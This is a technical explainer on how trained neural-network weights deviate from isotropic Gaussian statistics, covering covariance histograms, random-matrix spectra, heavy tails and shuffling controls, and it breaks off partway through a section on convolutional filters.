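# How trained neural-network weights depart from isotropic Gaussian statistics

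## What an isotropic Gaussian weight matrix looks like

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result on. Before training, a program usually draws each weight independently at random from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and a fixed variance, or from another simple distribution. Training then changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors, and afterward they no longer have the statistics of the original draw. These differences matter because much of the theory of neural networks assumes random weights throughout, and because the differences may reflect what the network has learned.

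Measuring those differences requires a baseline. A purely random matrix of ordinary size already has thousands of nonzero covariances, and its singular values fall steadily from large to nearly zero. A trained matrix departs from randomness only to the extent that it goes beyond these patterns.

### Layers, weights and isotropy

A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, takes a vector x with n entries and computes f(Wx + b). The weight matrix W has one row for each output unit and one column for each input, b is a vector of offsets, and f is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) uses a typical small example, a classifier for colour images of 3,072 numbers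 each, with three hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs. Its weight matrices are 512 by 3,072, then 512 by 512 (twice), then 10 by 512.

A convolutional layer, the standard layer for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Its input has c channels, which are the three colours in the first layer and the previous layer's outputs in later ones. Each output value depends on a k-by-k patch of pixels in all c channels, so each output channel has k²c weights. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) writes these weights as one row of a matrix, which gives the convolutional layer a weight matrix. Work on spatial structure uses a smaller unit. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) take the 3-by-3 slice that joins one input channel to one output channel and treat its nine weights as a vector. From here on, "filter"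 means such a slice, and spatial covariance is covariance between weights at different positions of the same filter.

Weights are isotropic Gaussian if they are independent normal draws with mean zero and the same variance σ². Their joint density is then proportional to exp(−Σw²/2σ²), which depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so weight vectors of equal length are equally probable whatever their direction. Independence alone does not guarantee this, because independent uniform weights fill a cube, which extends farther toward its corners than toward its faces. Normality is not enough either, since correlated normal weights are more likely to point in some directions than others. If correlated normal weights have mean zero, whitening them, or multiplying them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, makes them isotropic.

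### Where the assumption comes in

The most practical use of an isotropic Gaussian weight matrix is initialisation. Take a unit with n inputs. Before the ReLU, its output is a sum of n products of a weight and an input, so its variance is n × Var(w) × E[x²]. The inputs have come through a ReLU, which zeroes the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so E[x²] is half the variance of the previous layer's output. To keep the variance constant from layer to layer, ½ n Var(w) must equal 1, so the weights must have variance 2/n. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* derives this rule, which is called He initialisation after Kaiming He. Small errors of scale compound with depth. In one network with ten convolutional layers, weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 would shrink the gradient between the tenth layer and the second to about 1/17,000 of its size under He initialisation. An older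 scheme by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio draws the weights from a uniform distribution and does not account for the ReLU.

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on data. Fortuin and colleagues point out that this prior is nearly always an isotropic Gaussian.

Theorists make the same assumption when they study very wide networks. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) draw each weight of a one-dimensional convolutional network independently from a Gaussian with variance σ_w²/(c(2k+1)), where c is the number of channels and 2k+1 is the filter width. They then let c go to infinity. Each unit sums contributions from all the channels, so its input becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and a single equation gives the covariance between image positions in each layer from the covariance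 in the layer before. They use this equation to predict how deep a network can be and still train. The argument applies to the network at initialisation, because training makes the weights depend on one another and the central limit theorem then no longer applies in this simple form.

The last use comes from random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues and singular values of large random matrices. Thamm and colleagues treat its predictions as a "zero information hypothesis", so deviations from them indicate that a network has learned something. But they note that a network can also learn without such deviations. Suppose one network with random weights labels the data, and a second network of the same design learns to copy it perfectly. The second network's weights still look random, even though it has learned everything there was to learn.

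### Single weights

The marginal distribution of a layer is the distribution of its individual weight values, ignoring how they vary together. It has a heavy tail if extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian of the same variance. Two other distributions used for comparison are the Laplace and the Student-t. The Laplace density, exp(−|x|/b)/(2b), falls exponentially in |x|, while the Gaussian falls exponentially in x². The Student-t density is proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where the degrees of freedom ν set how heavy the tail is. For large |x|, this density falls as a power law. Its k-th moment is finite only for ν above k, as Fortuin and colleagues note, so its variance, ν/(ν−2), is finite only for ν above 2. As ν grows, the distribution approaches the Gaussian, so a small fitted ν means heavy tails and a very large one means the weights are practically Gaussian.

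The differences between the four distributions are small in the middle and very large in the tails. The table gives the expected number of weights, out of 10,000, that lie more than three, four or six standard deviations from zero when all four have the same variance.

| Distribution | Beyond 3 | Beyond 4 | Beyond 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 27 | 0.6 | 0.00002 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 73 | 12 | 0.5 |
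| Laplace | 144 | 35 | 2 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 138 | 62 | 19 |

Differences in the tails are hard to see in a histogram, because bars of height 12 and height 0.6 look the same next to bars in the thousands. Researchers therefore use quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plots, which show each weight against the value expected for its rank under a reference distribution. If the weights follow that distribution, the points lie on a straight line. If the weights have heavier tails, the points rise above the line at the right end and fall below it at the left. For example, the largest of 10,000 Laplace-distributed weights with standard deviation 0.14 would be about 0.85, whereas a Gaussian reference puts it near 0.53.

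### Pairs of weights

A weight matrix W with d rows and n columns has two covariance matrices. The covariance across rows treats the rows as d samples of a vector with n entries, which gives the n-by-n matrix W^T W/d. Its entry (j, k) is the product of the weights in columns j and k, averaged over all rows, so it measures how the weights on two of the layer's inputs vary together. The covariance across columns treats the columns as the samples, which gives the d-by-d matrix WW^T/n and does the same for two output units. Both formulas assume that the mean weight is zero. In each matrix, the diagonal entries are variances and the off-diagonal entries are covariances, whose expected value is zero for isotropic weights.

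Pixels and filter positions have a fixed order, so a picture of their covariance matrix can show neighbours varying together. But swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. This permutation symmetry makes the order of rows and columns in the middle of a network arbitrary.

In an isotropic Gaussian matrix, the covariance between two columns has an expected value of zero, but the measured covariances differ from zero by chance. In a 100-by-100 matrix with He initialisation, each weight has variance 2/100 = 0.02. The product of two independent weights has mean zero and variance 0.02² = 0.0004. An off-diagonal covariance averages 100 such products, so its variance is 0.000004 and its standard deviation is 0.002. Of the 4,950 pairs of columns, more than 200 will have a covariance beyond ±0.004 by chance, and the largest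 will usually be close to 0.008 in size. Dividing by the weight variance turns these covariances into correlations. A typical correlation is about 0.1 in size, and the largest is usually nearly 0.4, even though the columns are independent.

For isotropic weights, this sampling noise produces chance correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. In the 10-by-512 output matrix of the image classifier above, covariances across rows are computed from ten samples, so correlations of 0.3 are typical. A convolutional layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 4,096 filters, so chance correlations between filter positions are only about 0.016, and much weaker structure can be detected. A fair comparison needs a random matrix of the same shape and variance, so Fortuin and colleagues compare their trained covariances with those of isotropic Gaussian draws.

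### The spectrum

Any matrix W can be written as U diag(s) V^T, where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and the non-negative numbers s are the singular values. W maps the unit sphere of inputs to an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of W^T W, and their sum equals the sum of the squared weights. Since W^T W is also d times the covariance across rows, the singular values summarise the covariances of the whole matrix, and columns that vary together raise some singular values and lower others. "Spectrum" can mean either the singular values or their squares, and the distinction matters because squaring makes the largest values stand out more from the rest.

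For a large random matrix the spectrum is almost deterministic. Let W have N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, independent entries of mean zero and variance σ², and Q = N/M. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the density of the eigenvalues λ of W^T W/N as

f(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ), for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

with λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)². Outside this range the density is zero. In terms of singular values of W, the range runs from σ(√N − √M) to σ(√N + √M). The singular values inside it form the bulk, and any above it are outliers.

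The spread of the singular values therefore depends strongly on the matrix's shape. With He initialisation, the image classifier's 512-by-3,072 matrix would have singular values between about 0.84 and 1.99, a factor of 2.4. For a square N-by-N matrix, the lower end of the range is zero, and the singular values s, in units of √N σ, have the quarter-circle density √(4 − s²)/π for s between 0 and 2.

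In the 100-by-100 example √N σ is √2, or 1.414, which puts the upper edge at 2.83. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) places the best cut-off for discarding singular values as noise at 2.309 √N σ, or equivalently at 2.858 times the median singular value. The median of pure noise is therefore 0.808 √N σ, here 1.14. By the quarter-circle law, the tenth-largest singular value is about 2.28 and the ninetieth-largest about 0.22. The ten largest account for 31% of the sum of squares and the fifty largest for 89%. A trained matrix whose fifty largest singular values account for 89% of the sum of squares is therefore no more compressible, by this measure, than noise.

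The figure of 2.83 is a limit for large matrices. By Gordon's theorem, in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the average largest singular value of a Gaussian matrix is at most σ(√N + √M), so 2.83 is also an upper bound on the average here. Individual draws fluctuate according to the Tracy–Widom distribution, and the scaling in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) gives an average a little under 2.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. A singular value of 2.85 in a trained matrix of this size would therefore be weak evidence that it departs from a Gaussian, whereas a value of 3.5 would be very unlikely to come from the random draw.

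Gavish and Donoho also give an example of outliers with a known cause. They take a 100-by-100 Gaussian matrix, scaled so that the edge of its bulk lies at 2, and add two components of strength 1.7 and 2.5. A component of strength x greater than 1 produces a singular value near x + 1/x, so the top two singular values are near 2.29 and 2.9. The weaker component produces an outlier even though its strength is below the edge, because the noise increases its singular value. With a component of strength 1 or less, the top singular value stays at the edge, so a matrix with no outliers can still contain weak structure.

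### What a matching spectrum leaves open

The Marchenko–Pastur law does not require Gaussian entries. *Universality in Random Moment Problems* (2017) states that the limiting distribution is the same for any entries that are independent with mean zero and a common variance. Thamm and colleagues initialize their networks from Glorot's uniform distribution and note that the singular values have the same distribution as under Gaussian initialization.

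The individual weights, however, are distributed differently. Uniform weights with variance 0.02 all lie between −0.245 and 0.245, while about 830 of 10,000 Gaussian weights with the same variance lie outside that interval. A histogram of the weights therefore easily distinguishes the two matrices. The spectrum does not distinguish them when the matrices are large, so a spectrum that fits the law is not evidence that the entries are Gaussian.

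A spectrum that follows the Marchenko-Pastur law is not conclusive evidence that the weights are independent, because the spectrum reflects covariance and may not reveal dependence between uncorrelated weights. *A note on the Marchenko-Pastur law for a class of random matrices* (2012) proves the law for certain matrices with dependent entries, and cites an earlier proof for matrices whose rows are random points in a ball. In such a row, a large weight limits how large the others can be, so the weights are dependent although they are uncorrelated. *Universality of covariance matrices* (2011) extends finer results about the positions of individual eigenvalues to a large class of matrices in which only the columns need to be independent of each other.

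### Three senses of "heavy tail"

Researchers who study trained weights use "heavy tail" to describe individual weights, off-diagonal covariances and the spectrum. These are separate properties, and each can occur without the other two.

*Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) proves or collects results that show how the spectrum of a large matrix of independent Student-t weights depends on ν. When ν is above 4, the bulk follows the Marchenko–Pastur law and the largest singular value stays at its edge, so the spectrum is not heavy-tailed even though the weights are. The off-diagonal covariances also lose their heavy tails as the matrix grows, because each is an average over many rows. When ν is between 2 and 4, the bulk is unchanged, but the largest entries of the matrix determine the largest singular values.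 When ν is below 2, the variance is infinite and the bulk changes; for symmetric matrices, it acquires a power-law tail.

Spectra in the middle range are easy to misread. With ν = 3 and variance 0.02, the largest of 10,000 weights is typically about 16 standard deviations from zero, or 2.3. By the formula for added components, that one weight can push a singular value to roughly 3.2, well beyond the edge at 2.83, even though the matrix has no correlations. Randomly shuffling the matrix entries tests for this effect, because it keeps the marginal distribution and destroys the correlations. An outlier that survives shuffling therefore comes from large single weights. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists a power-law limit for the whole spectrum in this range. That conflicts with the Marchenko–Pastur theorem, which needs only a finite variance. If the spectrum of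 a matrix of practical size looks like a power law here, that is a finite-size effect.

The reverse case arises from stretching an isotropic Gaussian matrix along randomly chosen directions by factors that follow a power law, so that a few are large and many are small. Each weight becomes a weighted sum of many Gaussian draws and so remains Gaussian, with nearly the same variance everywhere as long as no single direction dominates. The spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. The covariances are larger than sampling noise, but the excess spreads over all pairs, so their histogram widens without developing a heavy tail. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) puts trained weight matrices in this category, with power laws in the spectrum but not in the elements. The paper uses this contrast to argue against explanations that begin from independent heavy-tailed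 entries, because those would produce power laws in both.

A few correlated pairs of columns are enough to make the distribution of covariances heavy-tailed. Suppose the 100 columns of the example are divided into 50 pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two columns of each pair and everything else independent. Every weight is still Gaussian with variance 0.02. Of the 4,950 off-diagonal covariances, 4,900 still scatter around zero with standard deviation 0.002. The other 50 are centred on 0.01, five standard deviations from zero, where almost none would fall by chance. The spectrum changes little. It remains a bounded bulk, and its upper edge moves from 2.83 to about 3.06.

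## Covariances between weights in small fully connected networks

Fortuin and colleagues measured the covariances between weights in a small trained network because they suspected that the isotropic Gaussian was a poor prior for Bayesian neural networks. All three layers departed from a Gaussian reference, so the weights are not isotropic. Outside the input layer, however, the weights may be uncorrelated, because independent weights can produce the same departures if some columns of the weight matrix have a larger variance than others.

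### The measurement

The network had three layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer and ReLU activations. It classified 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, so its weight matrices measured 100 by 784, 100 by 100 and 10 by 100. Fortuin and colleagues trained it for 450 epochs, or passes through the training set, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. The step size was 0.05 for the first 150 epochs, 0.005 for the next 150 and 0.0005 for the rest.

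They left out weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. Up to a constant, this penalty is the negative logarithm of an isotropic Gaussian density, so it pushes the weights towards the distribution being tested. They compared the weights with a set of isotropic Gaussian draws of the same size.

In every layer, the histogram of off-diagonal covariances had heavier tails than the Gaussian reference. The singular values of the first and third matrices also decayed faster than those of Gaussian matrices. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of Gaussian matrices of these shapes fall only from about 38σ to 18σ for the first matrix and from about 13σ to 7σ for the third, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights.

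The first layer's covariances formed a visible pattern. Each column of that layer's weight matrix corresponds to one pixel, and the columns for nearby pixels varied together. The other covariance matrices looked rougher than the Gaussian draws but had no recognisable structure.

The evidence consists only of histograms and pictures of matrices for one network design and one dataset. Fortuin and colleagues report no significance test and no effect size, such as the number of covariances beyond some threshold. The plots show that the tails are heavier, but readers can't tell from them whether ten pairs of columns are responsible or a thousand.

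The spatial pattern is enough to explain the heavy tail of the covariances in the input layer. The 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, of which 2,970 touch along a side or at a corner. That is just under 1%, about the same share as in the earlier 100-by-100 example, where 50 correlated pairs among 4,950 were enough to produce a heavy tail. The hidden and output layers have no such fixed neighbourhoods, and the source of their heavy tails is harder to identify.

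### The link between covariances and singular values

The two findings, heavier tails and faster decay, are related by simple algebra. As before, let C = W^T W/d be the matrix of covariances between the columns of W. Its eigenvalues λ, which are proportional to the squared singular values, satisfy

Σ λᵢ = Σ Cⱼⱼ

Σ λᵢ² = Σ Cⱼⱼ² + Σ Cⱼₖ² (the last sum running over all j ≠ k).

The first line holds because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The second line follows from applying the same fact to C², whose trace is the sum of all the squared entries of C.

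If two weight matrices have the same total variance but the singular values of one decay faster, its covariance matrix has more unequal eigenvalues. The sum of their squares is then larger, and because this equals the sum of the squared entries, some entries of the covariance matrix must be larger too. In the 100-by-100 example with weight variance 0.02, the expected sum for an isotropic matrix is 0.0804, with 0.0408 from the diagonal entries and 0.0396 from the off-diagonal ones. About half of the total therefore comes from chance covariances, and the sum for a trained matrix has to exceed 0.0804 before its spectrum looks unusual.

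But the identity fixes only the sum of the squared covariances, not how they are distributed, so faster decay of the singular values does not imply a heavy tail. The 50 correlated pairs in the earlier example, each with a covariance of 0.01, add 0.01 to the sum of squares, an increase of about 12%. Spreading the same 0.01 evenly over all the off-diagonal entries would raise their standard deviation from 0.002 to about 0.00224 and leave their histogram Gaussian. The identity also includes the diagonal, so unequal column variances increase the sum of squares and make the singular values decay faster, even when no two columns are correlated.

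### Heavy tails from independent weights

Unequal column variances also affect the off-diagonal entries. Suppose every weight is an independent Gaussian draw, but column j has its own variance vⱼ. The covariance between columns j and k is then √(vⱼvₖ) z, where z is the covariance of two independent standard normal columns. With 100 rows, z is nearly Gaussian and has variance 1/100. The histogram of all the covariances therefore mixes Gaussians of different widths, which gives it a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

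Kurtosis measures this effect. It is the mean fourth power of a quantity with mean zero, divided by the square of its variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. Averaged over pairs of columns, the variance of the covariances depends on the mean of vⱼvₖ, which is practically the square of the average column variance. It is the same as for an isotropic matrix. The fourth power depends on the mean of vⱼ²vₖ², which is larger. The kurtosis comes to approximately

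3 (1 + c²)²,

where c is the standard deviation of the column variances divided by their mean.

If half of the columns have variance 0.2 and the other half 1.8, the mean variance is 1, c is 0.8, and the kurtosis of the covariances is 3 × 1.64², or about 8. In a 100-by-100 matrix, the standard deviation of a covariance is 0.02 between two low-variance columns and 0.18 between two high-variance columns, compared with 0.1 in the isotropic case. About 30 of the 4,950 pairs would have covariances more than four isotropic standard deviations from zero, whereas an isotropic matrix would be expected to have fewer than one. A researcher who compared a histogram of these covariances with one from an isotropic Gaussian draw would see what Fortuin and colleagues saw, even though all the weights are independent.

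The singular values also decay faster. The expected sum of squared eigenvalues rises from 201 to 266, and the whole increase comes from the diagonal.

Unequal row variances, by contrast, widen the histogram of covariances without giving it a heavy tail. Every covariance between two columns is an average over the same rows, so all pairs of columns are affected equally. If half of the rows have variance 0.2 and half 1.8, the standard deviation of the covariances rises from 0.1 to 0.128, but the kurtosis stays close to 3.

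Unequal columns affect W's two covariance matrices differently. The covariances between columns become heavy-tailed, while those between rows become wider. In a square matrix the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvalues, so the increase from 201 to 266 must appear in both. It is in the variances of the column covariance matrix, but almost entirely in the off-diagonal covariances of the row covariance matrix. We therefore cannot tell from a spectrum that decays too fast alone whether a matrix has unequal variances or correlated weights.

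Heavy tails in the individual weights are a weaker explanation, at least for the hidden layer. If independent weights have kurtosis κ, a covariance averaged over d rows has kurtosis 3 + (κ² − 3)/d. Student-t weights with ν = 5 have a kurtosis of 9, so with 100 rows the covariances have a kurtosis of only about 3.8. Laplace weights, whose tails approximate those that Fortuin and colleagues found for single weights, have a kurtosis of 6, which gives the covariances a kurtosis of 3.3.

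Averaging is much less effective in the output layer, because each covariance between two columns is averaged over only ten rows. Even isotropic Gaussian weights give covariances with a kurtosis of 3.6, while Laplace weights give 6.3 and Student-t weights with ν = 5 give 10.8. The distribution of individual weights alone can therefore make the covariances in a single network's output layer strongly heavy-tailed.

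The table compares these cases with the 50 genuinely correlated pairs. All values are calculated for pairs of columns in a 100-by-100 matrix. The last two columns of the table show the results of two possible controls. The first divides each covariance by the standard deviations of the two matrix columns, which turns it into a correlation, and the second shuffles the entries of the matrix.

| Weights | Standard deviation of covariances (isotropic = 1) | Kurtosis of covariances | Kurtosis of correlations | Kurtosis of covariances after entry shuffling |
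|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 1.00 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Column variances 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.00 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Row variances 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.28 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 50 column pairs with correlation 0.5 | 1.12 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Unequal columns and correlated pairs give nearly the same kurtosis, 8.2 and 7.2. No inspection of the covariance histogram's tails would reliably separate them.

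### Why columns differ in scale

One source of unequal columns is the blank margin around MNIST digits, where some pixels are zero in every image. The gradient for the weight from pixel j to unit i is the pixel's value multiplied by an error signal for the unit, so it is always zero if the pixel is always zero. Without weight decay, that weight keeps its initial value through all 450 epochs. The weights from the central pixels do change, so the two groups of columns can end up with different variances.

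Permanently blank pixels alone cannot explain a very heavy tail if the trained columns end up with the larger variance. Even if a tenth of the columns had zero variance and the rest had equal variance, the formula above would give a kurtosis of only 3.7. But pixels do not divide sharply into blank and informative ones. A pixel that is dark in nearly all images receives few, small updates, while one in the middle of the image receives many, so the variance may change gradually across the image.

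Image preprocessing can make the weights from blank pixels correlated. Programs often subtract the average brightness from every pixel, which gives blank pixels a constant nonzero value. The weights from these pixels to a given unit then all receive the same updates. Because the updates differ from unit to unit, the blank pixels' columns become positively correlated. This correlation is real, but it contains no information about digits, because a constant input has the same effect as the unit's offset b. Excluding those columns from the analysis removes the problem.

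In the hidden layer's weight matrix, each column corresponds to a unit in the previous layer. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image has the same effect as a blank pixel, and one that is rarely active resembles a pixel near the margin. Raw covariances also partly reflect the relative scale of the layers, which can change without affecting what the network computes. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles one row of the first matrix and halves one column of the next.

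Training also creates differences in scale in larger networks. In *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, Ding (2026) studied transformers, the type of network used for language models. Ding took the root mean square of each row and each column of a weight matrix and measured the spread of the logarithms of these values. In models with 70 million parameters, the spread was about 0.03 at initialisation, which is the chance level for rows of 512 entries. After 30,000 training steps, it had risen to 0.174 for the rows of the attention layers' query matrices and 0.231 for those of their key matrices.

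A spread of 0.231 means that a typical row's scale is roughly a quarter larger or smaller than the median. Even this modest spread noticeably raises the kurtosis, which depends on the fourth power of the scales. If the logarithms of the scales are normally distributed and the weights are otherwise independent Gaussians, the covariances between rows have a kurtosis of 3 exp(8h²), where h is the spread. For the key matrices this gives 4.6, more than the 3.8 that independent Student-t weights with ν = 5 produce at 100 samples.

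The scale differences also change during training. Ding found that in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which are fully connected, these differences grew early and then shrank substantially. A covariance histogram from the middle of training could therefore have heavier tails than one from the end, even if the correlations were the same.

### Controls for scale and for single weights

The simplest way to correct for unequal columns is to use correlations instead of covariances. The matrix R of correlations between n columns has 1s on its diagonal, so the identity becomes Σ λᵢ² = n + Σ Rⱼₖ², and any excess over the isotropic value must come from the off-diagonal entries. Unequal rows still widen the distribution of correlations, by the same factor of 1.28 in the example above, so a careful analysis has to equalise the rows too. Ding did this by rescaling rows and columns in turn until each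 had a root mean square of 1. The study then examined the magnitudes of the rescaled values but did not measure correlations between them.

*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) describes entry shuffling as flattening the matrix into a list, permuting the list at random, and reshaping it into a matrix.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney used this control in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. To see how closely a matrix of a given size follows the Marchenko–Pastur law when its structure is gone, they shuffled a trained 4,096-by-384 matrix from a small image classifier. Its spectrum then fitted the law well, with a sharp upper edge. They also used the shuffled matrix to estimate the variance of the bulk, and they advise at least 100 shuffles. The estimate is slightly too high because shuffling keeps the sum of squared weights and so spreads the variance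 of the outliers over the whole matrix.

The same approach would supply the significance test that the covariance histograms lack. One computes a statistic, such as the kurtosis of the off-diagonal covariances, for the trained matrix and for 100 shuffled copies. If the arrangement of the weights did not matter, the trained value would exceed all 100 shuffled values with a probability of about 1%. Unlike a comparison with Gaussian draws, this test accounts for heavy tails in the distribution of single weights, since every copy contains the same weights.

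A significant result would still not prove that the weights are correlated, because shuffling moves weights between columns and so removes differences in column variance as well as correlations. In the table, shuffling lowers the kurtosis from 8.2 to 3.2 for the matrix with unequal column variances and from 7.2 to 3.1 for the matrix with correlated pairs. Only the Student-t matrix keeps its value. Entry shuffling therefore separates effects of the individual weight values from effects of their arrangement, which includes differences in scale between columns.

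Permuting the entries within each column keeps the column variances and destroys the correlations between columns, but it also evens out the row variances. Randomly flipping the sign of each weight keeps the scale of every row and column, because each weight's magnitude stays in place. If the trained matrix has a much larger kurtosis than its sign-flipped copies, heavy-tailed weights and unequal scales cannot explain the difference. Sign flips also remove the mean weight, so it should be subtracted from the trained matrix first.

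Recent studies apply entry shuffling mostly to spectra. *SETOL* (2025) reports that the trained weight matrix of a large fully connected layer in the image classifier VGG16 has a strongly heavy-tailed eigenvalue spectrum, which follows the Marchenko–Pastur law after the weights are shuffled. Shuffling keeps the value of every weight, so the heavy tail must come from how the weights are arranged, not from single large weights. The cause may be correlations, but rows and columns of very unequal magnitude would also give a spectrum that shuffling returns to the Marchenko–Pastur law.

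Other recent work looks instead for outliers that remain in the spectrum after shuffling. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) repeats the shuffle several times and counts only the outliers that persist. It calls them "correlation traps", although they do not depend on correlations between weights. A theorem in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) shows that a single sufficiently large weight causes one. *SETOL* associates them with an unusually large mean weight, which shuffling also preserves. In the 100-by-100 example, a singular value would begin to leave the bulk once the mean exceeded about a tenth of the weights' standard deviation.

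These tests cover spectra and large weights but do not show how correlations between pairs of columns are distributed, a question that the heavy-tailed histograms of Fortuin and colleagues leave open.

### What pooling networks hides

A single small network provides few samples. Combining many trained networks reduces the noise, but it can hide structure among hidden units because of permutation symmetry. The initial weights of all the units in a layer come from the same distribution, and SGD treats the units alike, so a trained network and a copy with two hidden units swapped are equally likely outcomes. Over many training runs, the expected covariance between columns j and k of a hidden layer must therefore be the same for every pair, however much structure each network has.

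Averaging correlation matrices across networks can hide correlations that occur in different positions in each network. Suppose ten networks each have 50 pairs of columns with a correlation of 0.5, and the positions of the pairs differ between networks. In a single network, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, these pairs lie about five standard deviations from zero. Averaging the ten matrices reduces the noise to about 0.03, but it reduces a correlation that occurs in only one network to 0.05. That pair then lies about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable among 4,950 pairs.

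Even for one network, a picture of a hidden layer's covariance matrix is uninformative because the order of the units is arbitrary. Ten groups of strongly correlated units would appear as ten clear blocks if the units were sorted by group, but would otherwise look like scattered noise. Fortuin and colleagues note that their method can find structured correlations between channels only at the input and output, where the order has a meaning. Their hidden layer may therefore have structure that isn't visible in the covariance matrix.

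Histograms of covariances do not have this weakness, because reordering the units moves the covariances without changing their values. The singular values do not change either. Researchers can safely pool these quantities across networks if they first compute them separately for each network.

The largest recent measurement on small fully connected networks averages over an ensemble. In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) trained 1,000 networks from Gaussian initial weights and another 1,000 from uniform ones. Each network had three hidden layers of 10 units and was trained on MNIST for 50 epochs, with average accuracy reaching about 89–90%. They analysed the three 10-by-10 weight matrices and left out the input layer's matrix, which is not square.

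For each matrix, they averaged 13 statistics over the 1,000 runs. These include the sum of all the weights, the sum of their squares, and sums of products of weights that share a row or a column. None of the 13 changes when the rows and columns are reordered in the same way. Their averages together determine the most general Gaussian distribution with this symmetry, which allows correlations between weights that an isotropic Gaussian does not.

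Before training, the statistics agreed with independent weights. After training from Gaussian initial weights, they differed from their initial expectations by 64 standard errors on average, and the differences grew from the first of the three matrices to the last. But these expectations assume that the variance stays at its initial value. The largest deviation, 372 standard errors, was in the sum of squared weights in the last matrix, which rose from 10 to 27. Most of the average difference could therefore come from growth in the size of the weights.

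The published averages allow a fairer comparison, with independent weights that have the trained mean and variance. For such weights, the squares of the ten row totals in the last matrix would add up to about 31, as would the squares of the ten column totals. After training, the sums are 20 for the rows and 35 for the columns. Dividing the differences by the number of pairs and by the variance gives an average correlation of about −0.04 between weights in the same row and +0.02 between weights in the same column. In the other two matrices, the average is about −0.02 for both rows and columns. These correlations are slight, but with 1,000 networks the sampling error is too small to explain them.

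Hirst and Ramgoolam conclude that the trained ensembles remain approximately Gaussian once the model allows for correlations, although specific deviations appear as the layers widen. Particular units can be much more strongly correlated than an average near zero suggests. If 50 pairs of columns had a correlation of 0.5 and another 50 had one of −0.5, the average would be zero. Both groups would increase the sum of squared correlations, which does not depend on the order of the units.

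## Covariances within convolutional filters

The nine positions of a 3-by-3 filter have a fixed order, unlike hidden units, because the top-left weight always multiplies the top-left pixel of a patch. Most layers also contain thousands of filters, which keeps the sampling noise low. Researchers therefore know far more about covariance within convolutional filters than about covariance between channels. Spatial covariance appears in almost every kind of image network and is the strongest covariance reported in these layers. Its share of a layer's total covariance is unknown, because the usual measurements would miss most covariance between channels.

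### From a weight tensor to a 9-by-9 matrix

A layer with c input channels and d output channels stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, or tensor, of size d × c × 3 × 3. Reading a filter's weights row by row gives a vector f with nine entries, and the layer supplies N = cd such vectors, one for each pair of an input and an output channel. With f̄ as the average filter, their covariance matrix is

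S = (1/N) Σ (f − f̄)(f − f̄)^T.

S has nine variances on its diagonal and 36 distinct covariances off it. Each row contains one filter position's covariances with all nine positions, so reshaping the row into a 3-by-3 square shows them in the layout of the filter.

The sum runs over all pairs of channels and does not depend on which channels a filter connects. Reordering the channels therefore leaves S unchanged, so researchers can safely pool filters from several trained networks. However, S contains no information about covariance between channels.

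### Two small image networks

Fortuin and colleagues applied this method to a convolutional network, which they had trained on MNIST in the same way as their fully connected one. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers with 64 channels each, followed by a fully connected layer. In both convolutional layers, the weights at neighbouring positions were strongly correlated. Weights at distant positions were negatively correlated in the first layer and uncorrelated in the second.

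The negative correlations in the first layer are estimated from only 64 filters, compared with 4,096 in the second layer, because MNIST images have one channel. With so few filters, sample correlations between uncorrelated weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.125.

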